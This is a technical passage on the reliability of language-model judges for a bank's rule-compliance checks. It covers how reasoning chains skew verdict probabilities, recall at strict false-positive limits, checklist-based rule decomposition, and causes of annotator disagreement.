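The wording of the scoring instructions can also change the scores. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a reliability score that falls when a judge's verdicts flip after a rewording that keeps the same meaning. It also falls when a stricter or more lenient rewording moves verdicts in the wrong direction. The bank could run both tests on its 500 labelled replies. If it changes the description of a score of 7, it should also refit the map.

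## Experiments with reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they give a verdict. This gives the bank's staff something to check and can make the verdict more accurate. It also changes what the verdict's token probability measures.

### Confidence after a single chain

A judge that answers at once bases the probability of "violation" on the rule and the reply, while a judge that reasons first also bases it on the chain of reasoning it has just written. If that chain ends with "so this is an implicit recommendation, and the assistant asked no questions", the next word is almost certain to be "violation". The uncertainty was in which chain the judge would write, so once the chain is written, the probability of the verdict no longer reflects it. This probably also explains why written reasoning narrowed the score distributions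 that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured.

Suppose the bank runs its judge ten times on the share-fund reply. Seven chains end with a 0.99 probability of a violation and three end with 0.01. The average is

$$\frac{7\times 0.99+3\times 0.01}{10}=0.696$$

or about 0.70, although every single run looks certain. With cut-offs of 0.033 and 0.7, a single run makes the bank either flag the reply or pass it, while the average falls just inside the range for referral. If 0.696 is the true probability, acting on one run costs about 2.1 on average and referral costs 0.3.

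In general, with $x$ for the rule and the reply and $z$ for a chain, the average is

$$P(\text{violation}\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(\text{violation}\mid x,z)$$

A single run gives only the last factor for one chain. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for this sum and for the probability a model gives when it answers without a chain. The bank could therefore get three different "token probabilities" from the same judge.

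A verdict's token probability after a single chain of reasoning can be almost 1 even when the verdict isn't stable. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a fact-checking study, gpt-oss-120b wrote a short piece of reasoning and then one of four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. But when another hosting service ran the same model on the same prompts, 62 of the 279 verdicts were different, although both services were set to pick the most likely token at each step.

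### Recall when few false flags are allowed

In *Reasoning's Razor*, the most detailed test of this problem, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran eleven models with and without reasoning. The models had to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe on nine benchmarks, and detect hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support, on six. Some models were general-purpose (Llama and Qwen2.5), some were trained to reason at length (such as QwQ-32B), and three were fine-tuned for one of the two tasks. To switch off reasoning in a model that always reasons, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block. In both conditions, they read the token probabilities of the two verdict words.

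Besides accuracy, they measured recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of violations the judge catches when the threshold is just high enough that it flags at most 1% of compliant cases. Each cell below gives the percentage with reasoning, then without.

| Judge | Task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Safety | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 55.1 / 57.4 |
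| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 85.7 / 83.1 | 53.3 / 54.4 | 68.2 / 69.6 |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate for every judge in the table. The fine-tuned safety classifier shows the largest contrast. If 50 of 1,000 replies from the bank's assistant were violations, the classifier would catch about 7 with reasoning and 20 without, with nine or ten false flags either way.

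A 1% limit on the false positive rate is stricter than the bank's costs require. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the same classifier with reasoning has a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%. If a missed violation costs 9 and a wrong flag costs 1, the total cost is about 249 per 1,000 replies. Without reasoning, at a 5% false positive rate, it is about 216. Switching off reasoning would still be cheaper for the bank, but by much less than the ratio of 40.0 to 13.8 suggests.

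Most of that classifier's gap appeared during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of violations with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on examples that contained written reasoning cut recall with reasoning to 13.8% and raised recall without it to 40.0%. QwQ-32B shows a similar gap without any safety fine-tuning, so training on these examples can't be the only cause.

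### Why better accuracy can come with lower recall

Imagine two judges that each score 1,000 violations and 1,000 compliant replies:

| Judge | Score | Violations | Compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 1.00 | 900 | 50 |
| | 0.00 | 100 | 950 |
| Without reasoning | 0.90 | 500 | 5 |
| | 0.60 | 300 | 195 |
| | 0.02 | 200 | 800 |

The judge with reasoning is more accurate at a threshold of 0.5 (92.5% against 80%) and has the lower ECE (0.075 against 0.114). But it gives its top score to 50 compliant replies as well as 900 violations, and no threshold can separate the two groups. A 1% limit on false positives allows only ten false flags, so this judge's recall at that limit is zero. The judge without reasoning catches half the violations with five false flags.

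Temperature scaling can't repair this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Rounding may cause some of the ties. If the software stores both 0.9999999 and 0.99999999 as 1, it loses the ordering that the logits still contain. A bank with access to the logits should keep the difference between them.

Mistakes in the benchmark labels could also produce this pattern. If 2% of the cases labelled compliant are violations, a good judge will give them high scores, and they alone will use up the 1% allowance. The measured recall would then fall as the judge improved. Relabelling the compliant cases with the highest scores would show how much of the loss is real.

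### How confidence changes along the chain

Chegini and colleagues also cut the chains off after each token and asked for a verdict at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as Llama-3-8B reasoned. In both tasks, the probability of the wrong verdict, averaged over all the false positives, rose steadily towards certainty.

They conclude that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. The averages alone don't establish this, because they cover only safe cases whose final scores were above the threshold. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities would rise, on average, in cases that turned out to be false alarms. The final scores are better evidence. After reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, yet only about 81% of its verdicts were correct. Without reasoning, more of its scores were between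 0.3 and 0.7, including many of those for wrong verdicts.

Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly called 1,095 safe texts unsafe. Reasoning also corrected 705 of these errors, but introduced 63 new ones on safe texts that the model had labelled correctly. A bank that judges each reply at a threshold of 0.5 would benefit from this change, but one that can tolerate very few false flags has to consider how confident the model is in its remaining errors.

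### Averaging chains, or averaging two modes

One remedy that follows from the formula is to run the judge several times and average the verdict probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does this for models that check the steps of an argument, and uses the entropy of the averaged distribution (a measure of how evenly it is spread over the verdicts) as the uncertainty score. When each run gives a verdict probability close to 0 or 1, the average is almost the same as sampling agreement.

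Ten runs give only a rough estimate near the bank's lower cut-off. If a tenth of all possible chains would end in "violation", the average probability is about 0.11 and the bank should refer the reply. But 35% of the time, all ten runs will end in "compliant" and the bank will pass the reply. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 runs. Like sampling agreement, the average can't reveal an error that the judge makes in every chain.

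Chegini and colleagues tried averaging the score with reasoning and the score without it. Suppose two replies both score 1.00 with reasoning, but 0.90 and 0.55 without. The averages are 0.95 and 0.775, so the direct score breaks the tie. For Qwen2.5-32B on the safety benchmarks, averaging gave 82.2% accuracy, slightly better than either mode alone. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was 33.0%, against 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without, so averaging recovered most of the recall lost with reasoning. It adds little computation for a judge that already reasons, since the direct verdict takes only one more short run.

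They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. This instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% on one benchmark from 21.5% to 40.1% when the model reasoned first. The instruction helped less without reasoning, though models still did better overall without it. For the bank, using such an instruction would mean putting the threshold back into the prompt, where it can alter the probabilities.

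### Guard models that do not reason

Guard models show the same clustering of scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and an optional image and outputs a probability of harm without generating any text. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%.

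ResponseGuard had an ECE of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. When it referred the least confident half of cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The bank needs this behaviour from a judge that refers doubtful replies. But Na gives no ECE for the reasoning guard, and the two models differ in size, underlying model and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Their average F1 scores were close, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard on harmful responses, and 75.9 and 78.7 on harmful prompts.

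An earlier, text-only study by the same author, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), does isolate the effect of reasoning on accuracy. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning text and once with only the labels. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On T5, a smaller and older model, removing the reasoning raised F1 from 73.0 to 80.0.

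The study's figures for recall at a 1% false positive rate (10.1% with reasoning and 44.8% without) come from a different comparison, between a reasoning guard and LeanGuard, a small classifier with another architecture. The Apple experiment is better evidence of how reasoning affects the ranking of cases, because it switched reasoning on and off in the same models.

Na argues that the reasoning chain mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When the text-only reasoning guard generated new chains, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. For GuardReasoner-VL, two chains for the same input led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time when the input was text alone and 7.8% of the time when it included an image.

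These figures show that averaging over chains could give such a guard only limited help. When a case splits seven to three, like the share-fund reply above, two chains disagree 42% of the time. Even if all the disagreement came from such cases, they would make up only 6% of the texts. Yet GuardReasoner-VL's average F1 of 79 on text responses corresponds to roughly one error for every two violations it correctly flags. Most of its errors must therefore recur in nearly every chain, and an average over chains would still be overconfident about them. Conditioning on one chain makes a single score extreme, but it doesn't explain why this guard's extreme scores are so often wrong.

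### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on factual questions and on multiple-choice tests of mathematics and other subjects. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. On trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, with nearly the same accuracy. (The published results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error and the count may really rest on five models.)

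Calibration depended on the kind of reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which the reasoning model considered alternatives or backtracked, its ECE on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing the part where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. Calibration improved steadily over the course of a reasoning model's chain of thought but not over an ordinary model's, and forcing longer chains didn't reliably help. Adding three examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompt also improved the ordinary models' calibration.

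Telling a model to consider alternatives doesn't always improve calibration. Hsiao's judges were hardly better calibrated when told to argue both sides. Results also differ when questions involve images. In *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025), reasoning models were consistently worse calibrated than chat models. In one pair, the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.325, compared with 0.188 for the chat model.

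Reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent, although a more consistent judge is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two answers. They checked whether the choice stayed the same when the order was swapped, and whether the choices among six answers fitted a single ranking. The judgments of gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, though the researchers call the benefit of deeper reasoning minor. When the judge first wrote one set of criteria per question and then applied it to every pair, the two kinds of inconsistency fell by 16% and 11%.

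### Differences of signal, metric and task

One of the Apple experiments helps explain the conflict with Yoon and colleagues, who measured only verbalized confidence. With the model, the texts and the metric held fixed, reasoning had opposite effects on two signals. These are QwQ-32B's average recall figures at a 1% false positive rate, on the safety benchmarks:

| Signal | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
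|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Verbalized confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

A likely reason is that a model can account for doubts in its reasoning when it writes a percentage, whereas the token probability mostly reflects which verdict the reasoning supports. Verbalized confidence still did worse than the token probability, though only slightly with reasoning, and its recall was zero on several benchmarks. The two signals ranked cases similarly, with average rank correlations above 0.8, so the bunching of written percentages probably caused much of the loss. Prompt wording also matters. With reasoning, the token probability caught 16.8% of violations under this experiment's prompt, which included a request for a percentage, but only 8.1% under the main experiment's prompt.

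Another part of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. ECE averages over all cases, while recall at 1% depends on the few compliant cases with the highest scores. Reasoning can therefore improve ECE but greatly reduce recall, as in the example of the two imaginary judges. A bank that refers doubtful replies needs calibration near its cut-offs, which neither metric measures directly.

Results differ between tasks even when the signal and the metric are the same. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination benchmarks, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false positive rate at the ordinary threshold was only 2.4%, which left few confident false positives to limit recall. Reasoning helps at strict false positive limits if it removes enough false positives to offset the greater confidence of those that remain.

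Reasoning's effect on accuracy also varies. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, compared one-word verdicts with reasoned ones for 13 small judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect against a reference. Eight judges were more accurate with one-word verdicts on mathematics, while eight were more accurate with reasoning on general questions. Reasoning raised one judge's accuracy on a set of ambiguous pronouns from 71% to 95%. Rule compliance could resemble either task. Spotting a banned phrase takes little reasoning, but the bank's rule has two elements and may depend on something the customer said six messages earlier. Na expects reasoning to help most with policies that take several steps to apply, which the standard safety benchmarks hardly test.

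### What the experiments cannot show about frontier judges

The models in the Apple experiment had at most 70 billion parameters, and current frontier models are far more capable. If a frontier judge wrongly flags fewer than 1% of compliant replies after reasoning, the loss of recall at the 1% limit could disappear, as it did on CovidQA. If it makes fewer errors but assigns full confidence to all of them, the loss could persist at stricter limits. The bank can't determine from experiments on small models which outcome to expect.

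Switching off reasoning with an empty block also puts the model in an unfamiliar condition, where it may behave differently than if it had been trained to answer directly. If a provider withholds token probabilities, the bank cannot repeat the main comparison or use its result. It can still ask for a percentage after the reasoning and compare verdicts across runs, but the evidence on those signals comes mostly from trivia, examinations and preferences between answers. None of these experiments measured how well the confidence a frontier judge states after reasoning matches its accuracy on a user-supplied rule.

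## Experiments that split a rule into checklist questions

A judge that reasons freely chooses which parts of a rule to check. The bank can instead turn the rule into a checklist of yes/no questions and compute the verdict from the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written criteria for language models, calls such questions atomic and a single overall judgment holistic.

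### From a sentence to questions

Suppose the bank's rule against recommending a particular investment without asking about the customer's circumstances has an exception for products that one of its human advisers has already recommended to that customer. For the share-fund reply, the questions and a judge's answers might look like this:

| Question | Answer that points to a violation | Probability of that answer |
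|---|---|---|
| Did the reply name a particular product? | yes | 0.98 |
| Did it recommend the product, openly or by implication? | yes | 0.70 |
| Had the assistant asked about the customer's circumstances? | no | 0.99 |
| Does the exception apply? | no | 0.95 |

The reply breaks the rule only if all four answers point to a violation, so one confident answer the other way settles the case.

Under other rules, meeting any one condition is enough. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Claude Opus 4.6 turned an airline's policy into 86 questions about six kinds of action. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Requiring all four would rule out nearly every cancellation, so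 for each action the model also wrote a formula joining the questions with "and" and "or".

Code can answer some of the questions, such as whether an adviser has already recommended the fund. In a single run of the airline test with GPT-4.1 as the agent, code checks alone raised the success rate from 50% to 68%, the judge's questions alone raised it to 57%, and both together raised it to 72%.

A third kind of rule adds up points. Suppose the bank treats a reply as a recommendation if it scores at least 3 points: 1 for praising a fund's returns, 2 for saying that similar savers choose it, and 3 for urging the customer to buy. If the judge gives these features probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, the expected score is 2.25 out of 6 points, or 0.375. The probability of reaching 3 points is about 0.56 if the features are independent, so the weighted score is not the probability of a violation.

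### Multiplying the answers, and the limits on the result

If the four answers about the share-fund reply are independent, the probability of a violation is their product:

$$0.98\times0.70\times0.99\times0.95\approx0.65$$

Without independence, the probability that $n$ conditions all hold can still vary only within limits:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all hold})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

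For this reply the limits are 0.62 and 0.70. Nearly all the doubt concerns one question, so the dependence has little effect, and the bank refers the reply at either limit.

Dependence matters more when many answers are each slightly uncertain. Suppose a reply has to meet ten requirements and meets each with probability 0.95. If the requirements are independent, the probability that it meets them all is $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. If failures never coincide, the ten 5% risks add up and that probability is 0.50. If the same 5% of replies fail every requirement, the probability is 0.95. The probability of at least one violation could therefore be anything from 0.05 to 0.50.

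Long checklists also make it hard for any reply to pass. With ten independent requirements, a reply would need a probability of about 0.997 on each to get below the bank's lower cut-off of 0.033. A judge that never gives a probability above 0.99 therefore can't pass any reply on such a checklist.

When any one condition is enough, the probability that at least one is met lies between the probability of the most likely condition and the sum of all the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger). For three exceptions with a probability of 0.1 each, the probability that at least one applies is 0.27 if they are independent, and between 0.10 and 0.30 otherwise.

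Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact joint probability, even when the answers depend on each other, if each question takes the earlier answers as given. The second question would then be "Assuming the reply named a particular product, did it recommend that product?" But this requires the judge's conditional probabilities to be calibrated too.

### Why one judge's errors go together

A judge's errors on one text often have a common cause. If it overlooks a message in which the assistant asked about the customer's income, it will get the question about circumstances wrong and may also misjudge whether the later reply was tailored to the customer. When a judge answers every question in one run, its earlier answers can also influence its later ones. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for such checklists, puts each question in a separate run to reduce this influence, but the judge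 can still misread the same message in every run.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the errors overlapped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 40 answers that human annotators considered faithful to their source passages, and an answer passed only if it met all ten requirements. On three of the requirements, the model wrongly failed about 54%, 40% and 31% of the answers. If those errors were independent, only 19% of the answers would pass these three, and the other seven could only lower the figure. Yet 34% passed all ten. The three requirements forbade going beyond the source, merging passages and giving unsupported answers, so one harmless sentence of synthesis could make an answer fail all three.

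On another task, grading security reports, Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the pass rates predicted the overall rate within two points. This is weak evidence of independence because they multiplied the rates separately for each of 12 simulated computer systems, which had only three correct reports each. If all three reports fail the same requirement, the predicted and actual overall rates for that system are both zero.

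Adding a second judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

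Judges can also err mostly in one direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the requirements that the experts marked as violated, but on only 22–49% of those marked as satisfied. If a rule required a "yes" on every item, such a judge would fail almost everything.

### Fitting the combination to human labels

The bank can use labelled cases to learn how to combine the answers, instead of assuming independence. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations with IT-help chatbots. Annotators and GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions, eight about qualities such as conciseness and citations and one about the user's overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, and the researchers kept its probability for every possible answer. A small neural network used all these probabilities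 to predict how a particular annotator would rate satisfaction from 1 to 4. It learned from 741 annotations of 250 simulated conversations.

On 223 real conversations, the model's own satisfaction rating had a root mean squared error of 0.90, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. Recalibrating that rating alone reduced the error to 0.78, and using all nine questions reduced it to 0.42. The correlation with the annotators rose from 0.14 to 0.35, which is still modest.

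Such a network can learn that two questions overlap, or that the judge answers one of them badly. Dropping the question about redundancy made no significant difference, but dropping the one about whether citations were present cut the correlation to 0.08.

The bank has 500 labelled replies with 63 violations, which is too few for a large network but enough for a simple formula. With $s_i$ for the log-odds that answer $i$ points to a violation:

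$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i s_i)}}$$

For the four questions, this means fitting five numbers. Because the formula adds up evidence, strong answers to three questions could outweigh a clear finding that the reply named no product. The bank can avoid this by multiplying the four probabilities first and fitting a curve from the result to the labels.

### One overall verdict against several answers

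Whether a checklist beats a single verdict depends on what the judge lists. Zhang (2026) compared designs that used the same models and inputs in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference fully supported the candidate. An answer that left something out counted as partially supported. The table gives percent accuracy on 400 cases from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts.

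| What the judge did | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall verdict | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Checked each claim in the candidate answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Checked whether the candidate covered each claim in the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |

GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it went through the candidate's claims, because every claim in them was correct. It recognized 87% when it went through the reference. The bank's rule is also about an omission, so its questions should come from the rule. A judge that examined only the statements in the reply could miss that the assistant never asked about the customer's circumstances.

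Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference's list of answers in half, so they contain almost exactly the error that the best design is meant to detect. On 60 cases that Zhang labelled by a looser standard, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than the overall verdict.

Asgari and colleagues tested checklists that grew from three to ten general questions. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions, and Sonnet 5.5 answered them about human-labeled texts from SummEdits (summaries) and RAGTruth (summaries and answers based on source documents). Each cell gives the percentage of good texts that passed, then the percentage of faulty texts that the judge caught.

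| Standard | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, no checklist | 91.1 / 76.0 | 80.6 / 88.1 |
| 3 questions | 86.3 / 77.4 | 77.5 / 92.5 |
| 6 questions | 79.5 / 80.8 | 55.6 / 96.2 |
| 10 questions | 76.7 / 83.6 | 41.2 / 95.0 |

Suppose the bank's judge had the error rates from RAGTruth, and 50 of 1,000 replies were violations. If a missed violation counts as 9 penalty points and a wrong flag as 1, the overall verdict would total about 238 points and the ten questions about 581. Flagging nothing would total 450. When the judge read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75% of the faithful texts passed, so most of the extra wrong flags came from failing a text for a single "no".

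A good checklist clearly improved judgments of the security reports. Without one, Sonnet passed every report that missed a planted security problem. With six hand-written questions per system, it rejected all of those reports and still passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With twelve questions written by Opus, it also rejected all the flawed reports but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones, mostly because the questions covered things the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Changing the judge model changed these figures by only a few points, though all the judges were Claude models.

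*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that a judge's accuracy depends on who writes the checklist questions. It used 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 51.5% of the time without a checklist, 54.6% with one it had written and 82.9% with one written by experts. The gap between model-written and expert-written checklists ranged from 22 to 28 points across the seven judges.

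*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that covers five ways of writing checklists, from prompting a model directly to breaking down dimensions that experts have defined. The library can score an answer by its share of "yes" replies, by weights or by token probabilities. In a test on 100 pairs of answers, GPT-5 scored each answer using questions that GPT-5-mini had written from the prompt alone. It gave the preferred answer a higher score in 75 pairs, a lower score in 10 and the same score in 15. The test did not compare these results with a single overall verdict.

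### Which questions do the work

A checklist's overall error rates don't show which questions cause the errors. Asgari and colleagues divide each failure among the questions using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. They imagine adding the questions to the checklist one at a time in random order. If a text must pass every question, the verdict changes to "fail" as soon as a question that the text fails is added. If the text fails $k$ questions, each is equally likely to be the first of them to be added, so each gets a $1/k$ share of the failure.

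A question's share counts as credit if the text is faulty and as blame if it is good. When only one question fails a faulty text, that text is the question's unique catch, and deleting the question would let the text through. In the first set of questions that Opus wrote for the security reports, 92 questions together received blame equivalent to 34 of the 36 correct reports. The 72 hand-written questions together received blame equivalent to one report.

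The researchers then had models review the questions for gaps and ambiguity, without new labels. After Opus revised the hand-written checklist four times, the share of correct reports that passed it fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Across all revisions of the security checklists, the models deleted 186 questions, of which 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame. Showing Opus labelled reports worked much better. After it saw 36 of them, its own questions passed 81–83% of correct reports instead of 6%, without losing a catch.

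Attribution can also protect a checklist from bad edits. The most reliable procedure did not delete a question if it was the only one to catch a violation, did not add questions blamed for errors, and froze questions that came from people or labels. It kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The test used only 8 systems, and a question that earned no credit may still catch a violation that the labelled cases don't contain.

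### Better verdicts and better probabilities

All these comparisons measured accuracy, agreement or ranking, and few studies measure whether a checklist improves calibration. Hashemi and colleagues did, and the smoothed ECE on the simulated conversations was below 0.05 for each of the four satisfaction ratings. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) fits a statistical model, of the kind examiners use to compare test questions, to a judge's ratings of documents. Its ECE was 0.054 against 7,080 human grades. In both cases a fitted model produced the calibrated figures, so the results don't show that splitting a question improves the judge's own probabilities.

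Rao and Callison-Burch report that Jev's probabilities for single yes/no criteria were calibrated on chemistry answers and health advice. But multiplying calibrated probabilities of 0.95 for ten requirements gives 0.60, even if replies meet all ten 95% of the time, so the bank has to test the final probability as well as the separate answers.

### Questions that depart from the rule

The most common fault in these checklists is a missing condition. The checklists that models wrote for *RubricBench* contained 26–54% of the experts' requirements, and most of their items matched none of those requirements. A checklist that covers an entire policy can still miss errors. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect actions violated none of the conditions in the questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request.

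An open-ended question can catch problems that the checklist's writer didn't foresee. The hand-written security questions caught none of the reports that left out an unexpected risk. A version that Opus had revised using labels included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all of those reports. Opus later deleted that question from nearly every checklist, calling it vague.

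When checklist questions overlap, a weighted score can count the same fault more than once. *Prosa* (2026) describes a method that splits broad questions into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. A rule can also be split into too many questions, since a judge has to get every part right. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited good answers so that each broke exactly one requirement. Two judges identified that requirement and no other in only 27% and 34% of cases. Showing the judges the broader heading above each requirement raised these rates to 31% and 37%.

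A question such as "Was the reply appropriate for this customer?" may also be vaguer than the rule it came from. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) screens out questions on which several judges often disagree. This requires no human labels, but a question that the judges all misread in the same way will pass. Qian and colleagues instead tried candidate questions on sample answers. When they selected only by how well a question separated answers and how consistently judges scored it, 18% of the selected revisions no longer fitted the task. Filtering by meaning first removed those revisions, but accuracy in choosing the better answer rose only from 48.1% to 49.9%.

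*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) ties each question to a verbatim quotation from the task instructions and lets the judge abstain when the record doesn't contain the answer. The resulting scores separated successful runs of AI agents from failed ones better than an overall rating did (AUROC 0.689 against 0.619). The score leaves out unanswered questions, and doing the same would be unsafe for the bank. If the judge can't tell whether the assistant asked about the customer's circumstances, the reply should go to a person unless another answer already clears it.

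Rules that require weighing several considerations are the hardest to split. Judges sometimes also weigh requirements that are meant to be binding. In one *RubricBench* case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code that the checklist required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Computing the verdict in code prevents this, but it doesn't help when the rule doesn't specify the weights. More elaborate weights may add little. When Qian and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed, four ways of weighting and grouping them gave accuracies within two points of each other.

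In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two replies. All seven found the first more cautious and the second more direct, but two preferred the first and five the second. The bank's compliance officers could also agree on every feature of the share-fund reply and still disagree on whether it amounts to a recommendation. The bank could leave that as one question, or fit the weights to the officers' past decisions. But even when Hashemi and colleagues gave their network each annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions, its predictions correlated at only 0.72 with that annotator's overall ratings.

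## Annotation studies of cases on which people disagree

Ten of the bank's compliance officers read the share-fund reply, and six called it a recommendation. The confidence a judge should report depends on why the officers disagreed. Some disagreements come from mistakes, while others would remain however carefully everyone read.

### Four causes of a split

In many rating tasks, more than one answer to the same question is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. On the paper's code page, lguerdan attributes it to missing context, imprecise definitions and fundamental disagreement among raters. Raters can also disagree because of careless errors, which can look the same in the data.

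| Cause | Example at the bank | What could remove the split |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | An officer skipped the last message | More annotators, or a second reading |
| Missing facts | The officers saw only part of the conversation | More evidence |
| Vague rule | The rule doesn't say whether "many savers choose this" is a recommendation | A better rule |
| Settled difference | Some officers read the rule strictly to protect customers, others leniently | None of these, unless the new rule takes a side |

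Suppose each annotator independently mislabels 10% of clear cases. Adding annotators solves the problem for majority labels, because the majority of a large panel will almost never be wrong. But a soft label would still average 0.9 for a clear violation, which makes carelessness look like mild doubt about the rule. Slips at that rate seldom explain a six-to-four split, because at least four of ten annotators would mislabel the same clear case only about 1% of the time.

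Missing facts and vague rules are easy to confuse. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. If the officers can't see whether the assistant asked about the customer's finances six messages earlier, the bank can show them those messages. But more messages won't help them decide whether "many savers in this position" amounts to advice, because the concept of advice is itself vague.

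Annotators sometimes disagree because of the categories they have to choose from. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), experts classified what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Agreement between two experts was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a language-model judge agreed with one of them about as well (0.52). Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised agreement to 0.67, but merging categories helps only if nobody needs the distinction between them.

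When a rule is vague or annotators have a settled difference of opinion, adding annotators helps measure the disagreement but doesn't reduce it. It also shows more reliably which side has the majority. If every possible share was equally likely beforehand and six out of ten officers call the reply noncompliant, there is still a 27% chance that most officers in a larger population would call it compliant. With sixty out of a hundred, that chance falls to 2%.

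### Scoring a judge against a split

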